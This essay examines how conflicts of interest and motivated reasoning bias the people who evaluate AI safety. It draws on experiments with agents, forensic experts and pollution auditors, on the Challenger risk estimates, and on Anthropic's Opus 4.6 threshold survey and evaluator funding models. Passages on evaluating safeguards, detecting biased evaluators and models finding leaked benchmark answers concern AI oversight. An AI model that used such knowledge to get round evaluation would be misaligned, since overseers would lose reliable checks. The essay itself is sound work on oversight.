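The bonus in the lawsuit experiment was only a dollar, and the players were about to bargain over the question they were guessing at. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, separated the partisan task from the impartial one more sharply. They put 112 people in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about a company called E-Settle. The buyer and seller each valued the company, and their agents publicly endorsed the figure or suggested changes before the buyer and seller negotiated a price.

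Each agent also wrote a private report, with instructions to value the company as impartially as possible. Only the experimenter would see this report, so a biased figure in it could not help the agent's client. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and any agent whose private valuation came within $3 million of that earned an extra $3.

The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. In a further experiment with another 112 people, the private valuations were $16.5 million and $11.3 million.

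The agents' private reports still favoured their clients, even though honesty now paid and dishonesty earned nothing, which suggests that they believed their figures. When the researchers asked how far their role had shifted their valuation, sellers' agents in the first of these experiments said it had added about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents said it had taken off about $0.1 million. Those shifts account for only about $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million. In the later experiment, the agents could bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure. Of all the agents, 57% took the bet, but only 25% had come that close.

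The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but they greatly underestimated how much. An overseer who says "I've allowed for my conflict of interest" may be telling the truth and still have allowed for only a small part of it.

Agents may instead have wanted to look consistent with the advice they had just given. Moore and his co-authors accept this possibility but reply that working professionals would feel the same pressure more strongly. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment by Simon and colleagues that also helps answer this objection. Participants with an assigned role were told that the judge had already decided the case, so nothing they said could affect the outcome, but their own verdicts still leaned towards their side.

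The agents' financial incentives made no significant difference to their private valuations. Some received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped their client would reward them with further business. Even the agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing from a partisan answer, leaned towards their clients. Letting agents chat with their clients beforehand made no significant difference either. Agents who never met their client leaned less, by $1.4 million on average against $3.5 million for the others, but that could have been chance.

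This fits the Anthropic employee's view that friends and colleagues sway people more than equity does. The experiment shows that belonging to a side can be enough to distort judgement. It isn't strong evidence that money doesn't matter, because the 56 agents were split across six combinations of role and pay, about nine in each, and were playing for a few dollars.

The order of events matters too. According to Kunda, telling people that they will have to justify their judgements reduces some errors, but only if they are told before they see the evidence. The agents in the experiment worked for a client before they tried to be neutral, so their situation is closest to that of a company employee who spends two months preparing the case for releasing a model and then joins the committee that decides whether it is good enough. The experiment gives less reason to worry about someone who has never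 argued for either side.

### When both people are honest

In the 1970s, psychologists who doubted motivated reasoning pointed out that nearly every result had another explanation. People might reach flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible. Kunda calls this the most damaging criticism of the research up to then. Economists call this kind of difficulty an identification problem, because the same data fit two different causes.

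Two overseers with no stake in the outcome read a report concluding that a filter is safe. Neither has heard of the evaluator who wrote it, and both think the evaluator is equally likely to be excellent, meaning always right, or useless, meaning no better than a coin toss. Before reading the report, the optimist was 90% sure that the filter was safe, and the pessimist was only 40% sure.

The optimist expects an excellent evaluator to report "safe" 90% of the time and a useless one 50% of the time. If the evaluator was equally likely to be either, the chance that it is excellent after a "safe" report is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%. The pessimist expects an excellent evaluator to report "safe" only 40% of the time, so the chance is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%. The optimist therefore trusts the report and the pessimist doubts it, though neither has made a mistake.

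When company staff trust reassuring studies more than critics do, this doesn't prove that personal stakes distorted their judgement, because they may have joined the company already thinking its systems were safe. Spamann (2024) describes the same difficulty with lawyers, whose predictions about their own cases lean towards their own side. Lawyers choose which side to work for, so some of the lean may have existed before they were hired.

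Kunda tried to separate the effect of personal stakes from that of prior beliefs by comparing people who shared the same beliefs but had different things to lose. She gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, although men who consume a lot of caffeine presumably have similar beliefs about it to women who do. The difference among women also disappeared when the article described the health risks as minor. This is good evidence that personal stakes affected the women's judgement, but it relies on the assumption that the men and women began with the same beliefs.

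Assigning roles at random, as the lawsuit and company-valuation experiments did, avoids that assumption. But nobody will assign shares in AI companies to safety staff at random. To find motivated reasoning in real overseers, a researcher needs a test that works with the stakes and beliefs they already have.

### Thaler's test

In an experiment reported in *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler asks people for the median of their beliefs about some quantity, which is the figure they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. They then receive a message that the truth is above or below their figure. The message comes from a source that may be reliable or unreliable, and they have to say how likely the source is to be reliable.

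Because of how the person chose the figure, "above" and "below" are equally likely to be true in their own eyes. Neither message should surprise them more than the other, and so neither should tell them anything about the source. Suppose that a reliable source always tells the truth, an unreliable one always says the opposite, and the person thinks the source is reliable with probability *p*. After the message "above", the probability that it is reliable is

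*p* × ½ / (*p* × ½ + (1 − *p*) × ½) = *p*

Thaler asked people for their median estimates on politically charged subjects such as crime and climate change, then showed them a message saying the answer was above or below their estimate. Optimists and pessimists give different medians, but each thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below their own, so each should trust both messages equally. If people trust the pleasant message more, their prior beliefs can't be the reason. In the experiment, people tended to trust messages more when they suited their party's view.

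The overseer who owns shares can take this test too. Testers at the company have made 1,000 attempts to get past a model's filter and counted the successes, but she hasn't seen the count. She says it is as likely to be above 100 as below. A coin toss then decides whether she gets a true message or a false one, and the message she gets reads "fewer than 100 got through". She should say there is a 50% chance that it is true, and she should say the same if it reads "more than 100 got through".

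One answer doesn't reveal much, and she can receive only one message about each count. Suppose that over forty such questions she gives the reassuring messages a 60% chance of being true on average and the alarming ones 45%. That 15-point gap is evidence that she wants the filter to work. A researcher could also ask her about a rival's filter, which she might care less about or even want to fail, and could compare her answers with those of colleagues who own no shares. An overseer known for his warnings might instead rate the alarming messages as more likely to be true.

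Several things could make the test fail:

- She may not give a true median. Safety staff often round up to be careful. If she says 100 but really thinks there is a 70% chance that the count is lower, then she should put the chance that the reassuring message is true at 70% and the alarming one at 30%. This honest gap of 40 points would look like extreme bias. The same thing happens if she gives an average, because a small chance of a disastrous count can pull the average well above the median. It helps to ask for the figure at which she would be equally happy to bet either way.
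- She may have views about how sources go wrong. If she thinks bad testers usually exaggerate, she has good reason to be more suspicious of "more than 100". Fixing the rules of the game with a coin prevents this, but it means that the test can't simply be applied to how she treats real reports.
- Her starting figure may already be distorted. If her shares led her to expect 100 when the evidence pointed to 200, she can still treat the two messages equally and pass.
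- She may have several stakes. Shares and a reputation for warnings might pull in opposite directions and leave no gap, and a panel split between the two kinds of overseer could look unbiased on average.
- She may recognise the test. Anyone who understands the arithmetic can answer 50% every time.

The test also works only when someone knows the right answer. It can be used for attacks on a filter, but not for the chance of an AI catastrophe, because no source knows enough to send either message honestly. An overseer who showed a gap on questions with known answers might well show one on the others, but that is a guess the test can't confirm.

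### Do experts do better?

Most people in these experiments were students or volunteers playing for small sums of money. Overseers of AI are usually specialists with professional standards and reputations to protect, so their judgement may be harder to distort.

Moore and his co-authors tested 139 auditors from one of the four biggest American accounting firms. Each read five accounting problems, chosen because the rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors imagined that the company whose accounts they were judging had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor considering buying into it. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. When the auditors worked out the correct figures themselves, the first group also leaned towards the company, but that difference was not statistically significant.

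The participants had good reason to be careful. The title of their consent form included the words "Auditor independence and bias." They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and some worried that this would damage their own reputations. Years of experience made no difference to the results.

This shows that professional training doesn't make people immune to bias from personal stakes. No untrained group answered the same questions, so we can't tell whether training reduces the bias. The effect was modest, at about one extra approval in every twelve or thirteen decisions, and the auditors still rejected most of what they saw. The roles were imaginary, whereas a real auditor who wants to keep a client has a stronger reason to favor that client, but also more to fear from a lawsuit.

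In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan writes that people's wishes can bias slow, deliberate analysis as well as snap judgements, and that some researchers have found this effect in expert scientists.

Babcock and her colleagues doubt that experience teaches litigants about their own bias, though it might help if it did. To learn this, a lawyer would have to go to trial many times, do worse than expected, and then blame her own judgement instead of the judge's. Overseers of AI get even fewer chances to learn this way.

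Concern for reputation can improve or distort judgement, depending on the audience. Kunda reports that people who expect to justify their views to others think more carefully and make fewer common errors. But when people know what their audience wants to hear, their judgement tends to move towards it. Moore et al. cite research in which auditors who felt answerable to the client were more likely to give a favourable report than those who felt answerable to colleagues in their own firm. An overseer's reputation should therefore protect her judgement if it depends on people who mainly want her to be right, but it may distort her judgement if it depends on a company's executives or a movement that expects warnings.

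The objection about small stakes is harder to settle. Three dollars may be too little to make anyone try hard to be accurate, but the rewards for partisanship were just as small, and the bias appeared anyway. Some evidence comes from people with more at stake. Babcock and Loewenstein describe a study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which also found self-serving ideas of fairness. Autor explains that both sides were asked which other districts they thought were a fair comparison. Real salaries depended on the negotiations, but as he points out, the study was not an experiment, and negotiators may have deliberately named districts that helped their case.

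Larger rewards for accuracy might not help much. Kunda suspected that people who want to be right but also want a particular answer may work harder to justify the answer they want. When she wrote, nobody had seriously tested this.

An overseer with a large shareholding has a million times more money at stake than the agents with their $9 fees. She also has far more reason to judge correctly, because a mistake could hurt a great many people. Moore and his co-authors expect the pressure towards bias to be stronger, because the rewards for it are usually immediate and certain, while the penalties for error are distant and may never come.

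## How employers, funders and clients shape risk judgements

In the company-valuation experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, agents favoured their clients even when paid a flat fee. Overseers of AI may well likewise reach conclusions that suit the developer that employs them, the foundation that funds them or the regulator that asks for their opinion. This can happen in at least four ways, which call for different remedies.

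Suppose a third-party evaluator tests a developer's model and reports that its safeguards are good enough. The evaluators may have started to see things the developer's way once they agreed to work for it, which psychologists who study expert witnesses call the *allegiance effect*. They may also depend on the developer for their next contract, or for access to its next model, and be reluctant to annoy it. Or the developer may have chosen them because they already thought well of safeguards like these, in which case working for it didn't change their view. Finally, evaluators who spend months inside a company may come to agree with its staff because they share the same information and culture. This could be bias, but it could also be learning, since the staff know things that outsiders don't.

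Paying evaluators from a source other than the developer might make them less dependent on it, but this would do little if everyone qualified for the work already agreed with the developer.

### The same files, scored for two sides

Some American states can keep sex offenders confined after their sentences end if experts think they are too dangerous to release. The state and the offender's lawyers often hire their own experts. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) reports that in real cases, opposing experts who used the same test on the same offender tended to give scores that helped their own side. But lawyers choose their experts, so each side may have found experts whose scores already tended to favour it.

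Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders' files and misled them about who the client was. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered experts free training in two standard risk tests if they agreed to come back and score files for an out-of-state justice system at $100 a file. Of the 118 who signed up, 108 returned three weeks later. A retired lawyer working with the researchers then briefed them for 15 minutes, telling a randomly chosen half that he represented the prosecution and the other half that he represented the defence. Everyone scored the same three files from real cases, and some scored a fourth. Only four people guessed that the job was an experiment.

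One of the tests, the PCL-R, rates psychopathic traits on a scale from 0 to 40. On all three main files, prosecution experts gave scores about three points higher on average than defence experts did. The largest difference between the groups on either test was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert scored an offender higher than about 80% of defence experts did.

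A court usually hears one expert from each side, so the researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert. In 29% of these pairs, the prosecution's PCL-R score was more than six points higher. Measurement error alone would produce such a gap less than 3% of the time. Assessors commonly treat a score of 30 or more as a sign of high risk, so six points can change the conclusion. The effect was smaller on the other test, the Static-99, which leaves less to the scorer's judgement.

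The experts all read the same files, and the researchers assigned them to sides at random, so neither differences between offenders nor the experts' earlier opinions can explain the gap. Some part of being engaged by one side must have shifted their scores. It could have been the lawyer's briefing as much as any loyalty to the client, because the experiment didn't separate the two. Without a neutral group, the experiment also can't show whether both sides moved or only one. Nor can it show whether the experts believed their own scores, because they gave them to the client, unlike the agents in the company-valuation experiment, who reported privately.

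The experts didn't think of themselves as partisan. The researchers later sent the experts their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to this kind of bias. Public-sector experts named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones. Neither experience nor specialism predicted how far the scores differed. The effect was an average across the experts, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that some showed no bias.

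Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess a child's allegation of sexual abuse. Each participant was randomly told that they had been engaged by the defence, the court or a lawyer supporting the prosecution. The three groups did not differ significantly in how credible they rated the allegation, but those assigned to the defence emphasised evidence against it more than those assigned to the prosecution's side did. The study was smaller than planned and paid participants a few euros, so it could easily have missed a modest difference in the ratings. Otzipka and Volbert also describe an earlier study in which assessors favoured the side that engaged them mainly when the evidence was ambiguous, which fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning.

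The result about emphasis is worrying for AI. Two evaluators could agree that a model falls just below a capability threshold, but one might focus their report on the tests the model failed and the other on the tests it nearly passed. Officials who read only one report might make quite different decisions depending on which one they read.

### Experts who already agree

Selection can imitate allegiance. It helps to split an expert's score into three parts:

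score = truth + habit + pull

If the prosecution's expert scores an offender six points higher than the defence's expert, the gap could come from the experts' usual tendencies to score high or low, from the effect of working for their clients, or from both. The offender's true score can't explain it, because it is the same for both experts. Murrie and his co-authors randomly assigned experts to the two sides to make the groups' usual tendencies equal on average, so that only the effect of the client would remain.

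Outside experiments, experts' views also affect which side they work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty whether they would assess a defendant in a capital case for the prosecution, the defence or the court. Most of them, 140, would work for any of the three, and 42 would work for none. Another 18 would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution, while nobody would work only for the prosecution. The 18 who ruled out the prosecution averaged 2.0 on a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty, compared with 3.3 for those who would work for any of the three.

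The filtering in Neal's survey affected only one side and a minority of experts. Experts reported what they would do, and the survey did not test whether their views affected their assessments. Still, a lawyer who sees only the experts willing to take the case is choosing from a self-selected group.

People's views on AI risk affect where they choose to work. Someone who thinks that building frontier models is reckless may refuse to work for a developer, and someone who thinks the fears are silly is unlikely to apply to a nonprofit that studies how AI might escape human control. Funders then choose which researchers to support. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, use the term "industrial selection" for what happens when an industry funds researchers who already hold favourable views and does not otherwise interfere with their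 work. Funding leads to publications and promotions, so over the years these researchers can come to dominate a field without any of them changing their minds.

Suppose ten honest researchers estimate the chance that a safeguard will fail. Their estimates are 2%, 4%, 6% and so on up to 20%, and average 11%. A developer that funded the five most confident in the safeguard would read reports averaging 6%, while a foundation that funded the five most worried would read reports averaging 16%. An investigator who questioned all ten about their motives would find nothing wrong, because the gap comes from which researchers each funder chose.

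### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The forensic experts worked for their client for about a day. An auditor who hopes to keep a client for years has a stronger reason to please. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test what happens when that reason goes away. Factories there with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each factory hires and pays its own auditor.

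The system already had safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, could strike off anyone who filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

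The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a new system:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, a step called a *back-check*. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

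Towards the end, the researchers also back-checked some factories under the old system. They found that 56% of readings met the legal limits, but the auditors had reported a figure 29 percentage points higher. Under the new system, the gap was about five points.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits barely rose. The size of the effect depends on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. It roughly halves if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped, although the researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

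In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution under the new one. So the results can't be due to better auditors volunteering for the new system.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution at the factories in the new system jumped just when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which hints that the pay incentive was important. Duflo and her co-authors also argue that the changes depend on each other. With back-checks alone, for instance, an auditor would still gain from a reputation for leniency, since factories would still choose whom to hire.

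### What one report cannot reveal

Under the old system, an auditor might report that a chimney emitted 140 milligrams of dust per cubic metre, just under the limit of 150. Nothing in that report looks wrong by itself, but 73% of the dust readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, a pattern visible only when the reports are compared.

The back-checks ruled out two innocent explanations for this pattern: that factories cleaned their emissions just enough to comply, and that the state had set the limit at a level most factories could narrowly meet. When the engineers measured the dust themselves, only 19% of readings fell in the narrow band just below the limit, and 59% were over it.

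A back-check separately measures the truth term in the formula above, so subtracting its result from the auditor's report leaves habit plus pull. Random assignment makes the factories and auditors in the two systems alike on average, so comparing the systems shows how much of that remainder comes from the way auditors are hired and paid.

Researchers could test whether clients influence AI evaluators by giving thirty evaluators the same test results, telling half that the developer had commissioned the review and the rest that a regulator had, and comparing their conclusions. A second team could also repeat a random fifth of an evaluator's tests without warning, which would catch an evaluator who had made only a few weak attempts to get past a filter. The second team would need the same access to the same version of the model, but developers replace versions quickly. There are also few evaluators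 available. NPR quotes an estimate of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and many of their staff know each other.

Back-checks work for pollution because a second engineer can measure the same chimney. For AI, they could check a filter's failure rate but not a forecast that a future model will escape human control, because a second expert could only offer another forecast. The new system in Gujarat also worked on auditors many of whom were apparently making up numbers, and it made lying less profitable. A sincere evaluator who leans towards a client might not respond in the same way, since the agents in the company-valuation experiment stayed partisan even when they were paid for accuracy. Random assignment would still help by stopping developers from picking evaluators for their leanings.

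### The odds of losing a space shuttle

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At management's figure, he observed, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

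In a later memoir, Feynman described asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would cut a flight short. The engineers' answers came to 1 in 200 or 1 in 300, but the manager eventually said 1 in 100,000.

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. If the chance of a loss had been 1 in 100 on each mission, the chance of losing two or more would have been about 39%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. Their estimate was far too low, but the record of losses doesn't show why they got it wrong.

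Feynman suggested two reasons. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to keep the agency funded, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, in which case they were hardly communicating with their own engineers. Loyalty to NASA can't be the whole explanation, because the engineers worked there too. Selection is also possible, if NASA tended to promote people who sounded confident. Some of the disagreement may have been about what the number meant. NASA officials argued that the probability of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and Feynman asked whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

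The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before the accident. That would happen about 79% of the time even if the risk were 1 in 100 per flight, so the record would not have shown anyone that their estimate was too low. Feynman noticed that NASA kept treating a safe return as evidence that known faults were acceptable. A whole organisation can pick up that habit, and newcomers would learn it as normal practice.

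The *Challenger* estimates show that people in one organisation can disagree a thousandfold about a risk, and that those with more reason to be optimistic can be further from the truth. The estimates are weaker evidence about allegiance than the forensic experiment, which randomly assigned participants to the side they worked for.

### When insiders and outsiders disagree

A gap between two groups is even harder to interpret when nobody knows the right answer. In October 2026, Anthropic published *The AI Expectations Gap*, which compared a survey of 10,980 American adults with one of 1,334 of its own staff. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by then, while American workers expected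 28% of theirs.

Anthropic's staff may be biased because they work for a company whose value depends on what people expect of AI, and many own shares in it, but they largely agreed with the public about what AI can do now. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought current AI could already design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. Their forecasts differed much more, with nine in ten staff expecting AI to manage this by 2027, compared with only 38% of the public.

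This agreement counts against the idea that staff simply exaggerate whatever their company sells. They may still be biased, though, because a forecast leaves more room for wishful thinking than a description of what a product does today.

Selection alone could produce the whole gap, without anyone changing their mind after joining. If people who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 were about sixteen times as likely to join Anthropic as people who don't, a population in which 39% expect one would produce a staff in which 91% do. That ratio is plausible for an AI company, because someone who thinks AI has nearly reached its limits has little reason to apply.

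Better information could also explain the gap. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* points out that staff have larger budgets for AI tools and often try models before the public can. TecnoAndroid objects that if access explained the gap, the groups would also disagree about what AI can do today. That is a reasonable point, but people can agree about the present and still disagree about how fast AI is improving. Staff who have seen several unreleased models, each better than the last, have evidence the public lacks about the speed of improvement.

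Experience with AI seems to explain at most part of the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to manage at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of Americans who had never tried it and 96% of Anthropic's staff. Even this comparison may overstate the effect of experience, because people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to use it.

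It is also unclear which way the staff's interests push them. Most of them expected American unemployment to exceed 12% by 2030, while most workers expected it to stay at or below about 8%. High expectations of AI may please investors, but the prospect of mass unemployment tends to attract regulators.

By the end of 2027, it should be fairly clear whether AI can carry out a study on its own, and so which group forecast better. Even if the staff turn out to be right, they may have been right for poor reasons. To separate the effect of whom it hires from the effect of working there, Anthropic could ask applicants for their forecasts before deciding whom to hire, then ask both the new staff and those it nearly hired again a year later. If the new staff had become much more optimistic and the others hadn't, working there would be the likely cause. The company would still have to find out whether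 the new staff had learned something or absorbed its culture.

### Who should pay the evaluator?

METR and Apollo Research have different funding policies. METR is funded mainly by donations and has accepted no money from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it makes significant use of free access to developers' models. Apollo charges its clients a fair market rate. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses any work where pay depends on the result, turns down separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

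METR refuses fees from developers, but they still control its access to their models. According to NPR, METR has said that its work with unreleased models and its free computing give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It also disclosed that some people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff, which refusing fees can do little to address.

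Apollo argues that AI evaluation should grow into an established industry and that its evaluators deserve fair pay. The Gujarat experiment gives some support for fair pay, because auditors who were paid less than the measurements cost often didn't take them. But those auditors were earning the market rate, and a market rate covers the cost of good work only when clients want good work. Many of the factories wanted a clean report and didn't care about the measurements, so the rate was low.

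Apollo's rule against pay that depends on the result prevents a developer from withholding the fee after a bad report, but the developer can still take its next evaluation elsewhere. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if they didn't get the top grade. Duflo and her co-authors cite a study by Strobl and Xia of companies that had ratings from two agencies, one paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake, as one would expect if dependence on clients affected its ratings.

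The evaluation fee may also be a small part of an evaluator's relationship with a developer. Accenture, which Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator, also has a business promoting Anthropic's tools to other companies. NPR found that the press releases about the evaluation work did not mention that business.

Several proposals would take the choice of evaluator away from developers. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund that would select and pay the evaluators. It suggests a contribution of 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, which it estimates at about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and evaluators would have to move on from a company after a set period.

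Kalkar and her co-authors would make the payments compulsory. A separate administrator would collect them, and a committee would oversee the assignment of evaluators. A company could challenge an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but couldn't choose the replacement. Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use. The reserve could pay for back-checks like those in Gujarat.

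| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What the evaluator still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, and a European contract | The developer and METR, by agreement | Donors, access and free use of models |
| Apollo Research | The client, at a market rate | The client | Repeat contracts and access |
| Koivula and Tlaie | Companies, through a common fund | The fund | The fund, and access |
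| Kalkar and colleagues | Companies, through compulsory fees | An administrator, with a committee | The administrator |
| Gujarat experiment | A fund raised for the study | Researchers, at random | Accuracy, in the second year |

The compulsory version looks stronger to me on paper, because a company that dislikes a voluntary fund's findings can stop contributing.

Rotation looks like the weakest part of either plan. Gujarat already limited audit firms to three years at the same factory, yet its audits were unreliable, and the auditors still needed the next factory to hire them.

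Neither kind of fund would remove selection bias, because an administrator who assigned evaluators at random from a group that shared one outlook would only get evaluators with that outlook. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British firm that assesses critical systems, told NPR that people with enough expertise to evaluate AI will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

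### Does philanthropic money have a side?

Kalkar et al. warn that ideology, as well as industry, can capture independent evaluation. Applied to donations, the charge is that foundations worried about an AI catastrophe fund evaluators who share the worry, then cite their findings as independent evidence. Bak-Coleman et al. wrote about companies, but the mechanism they describe works for any funder with a view. In the example of the ten researchers, the foundation read an average of 16% without asking anyone to exaggerate.

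The AI evaluator METR describes its purpose as providing evidence so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes, and donors who think such mistakes unlikely have less reason to give. Its supporters are fairly varied, though. They include the Pew and Packard foundations, the British government's AI Security Institute, and funds that specialise in catastrophic risks. An evaluator with many donors can risk disappointing one of them, provided they don't all want the same answer.

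METR has also published findings that don't fit the view that AI is rapidly becoming more dangerous. In an experiment it ran in 2025, experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. This shows that its staff will report a result that many of their supporters would not have expected, but it is less informative about how they choose what to study. An organisation that looks only for rogue agents can report every test honestly and still leave readers focused almost entirely on that risk.

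Kalkar and her co-authors similarly complain that the field concentrates too much on catastrophic risks and too little on everyday harms. They also have a stake, since two of them organise a university initiative that tests AI in real-world use. They propose that lawmakers decide which risks need independent checks, so that evaluators can't set their own agenda. This would limit the donors' influence, but the politicians making the choice would have donors too.

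Foundations could act sooner by asking applicants to record what they expect to find before the work begins, and by giving some of the money to competent teams who expect to find little danger. If worried and unworried teams ran the same tests on the same model and reached different conclusions, readers would know that the difference came from the teams.

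## When only the unwelcome answers are checked

A company can tilt a result without choosing anyone for their views, by checking unwelcome findings harder than welcome ones. This *unequal scrutiny* is often a form of motivated reasoning, as when heavy coffee drinkers in Kunda's experiment found more fault with a study linking caffeine to harm. It can also come from an ordinary wish to clear up answers that look odd. Even if each check is careful and honest, the result can be wrong because nobody checked the welcome findings as hard.

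### Sixteen people and an entry-level job

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had to decide whether the model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. A model with that ability might speed up the development of more powerful AI, so Anthropic's safety policy tied the ability to stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4).

Anthropic had hoped to rule this out with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. But according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores that the company had set as the limit for clearly ruling it out. The decision therefore rested mainly on staff's impressions of how the model handled long, complicated tasks, and on a survey of employees.

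METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that sixteen people took part in that survey. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. Eleven chose the lowest option, and five chose something else. Anthropic sent the five direct messages to clarify what they had meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It explained that some of the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, and that others had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

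One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be right, but Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR said it would be more accurate to report that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it wrote two versions of its review, one of the original text and one that allowed for the corrections.

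Anthropic had a good reason to contact the five. They may have said yes because they pictured an easier threshold than the real one. But others may have said no because they pictured a harder one, and Anthropic could not discover that mistake by writing only to the five.

### What honest follow-up does to the count

Suppose 4 of 16 people would say yes after thinking carefully, and the other 12 would say no. Each person has a 20% chance of giving the wrong answer at first, through haste or misreading. A follow-up conversation always brings out the careful answer, and nobody applies any pressure.

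On average, 3.2 of the 4 people who should say yes do so, as do 2.4 of the 12 who should say no, for an initial total of 5.6. Contacting everyone who said yes removes the 2.4 mistaken yes answers and leaves 3.2. Nobody contacts the people who said no, so an average of 0.8 mistaken no answers remains.

| Whom the company contacts again | Expected number of yes answers |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.6 |
| Only those who said yes | 3.2 |
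| Only those who said no | 6.4 |
| Everyone | 4 |

Here the one-sided check brings the count closer to 4 than no check does. But if more than a third of the group would say yes on reflection, it does worse than no check. With ten such people out of sixteen, the expected count is 9.2 with no follow-up and 8 when the company contacts only those who said yes. The third row shows the same error in the direction of alarm, as might happen if a campaign group ran the survey and queried only the reassuring answers.

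One-sided checking does the most damage when the aim is to report that nobody said yes. Suppose exactly one of the sixteen would say yes on reflection. Without follow-up, the chance that the survey records no yes answers is below 1%, because some of the others will say yes by mistake. If the company checks only the yes answers, it removes those mistakes, and the chance rises to 20%, because the one person only has to say no by mistake at first. If it contacts everyone, the chance is zero.

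Anthropic's benchmark corrections include a small example of uneven checking that runs against its commercial interest. After releasing Opus 4.6, it improved its method for detecting when the model had found leaked answers during a web research test. The new method flagged three more answers from the model working alone, and Anthropic marked all three wrong without rerunning the questions. When it reran eleven flagged questions for a team of agents, with the leaks removed, eight answers were still right. Some of the three would probably have been right too, so the published single-model score, which the correction lowered by about a quarter of a percentage point, may be slightly too low.

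### METR's verdict

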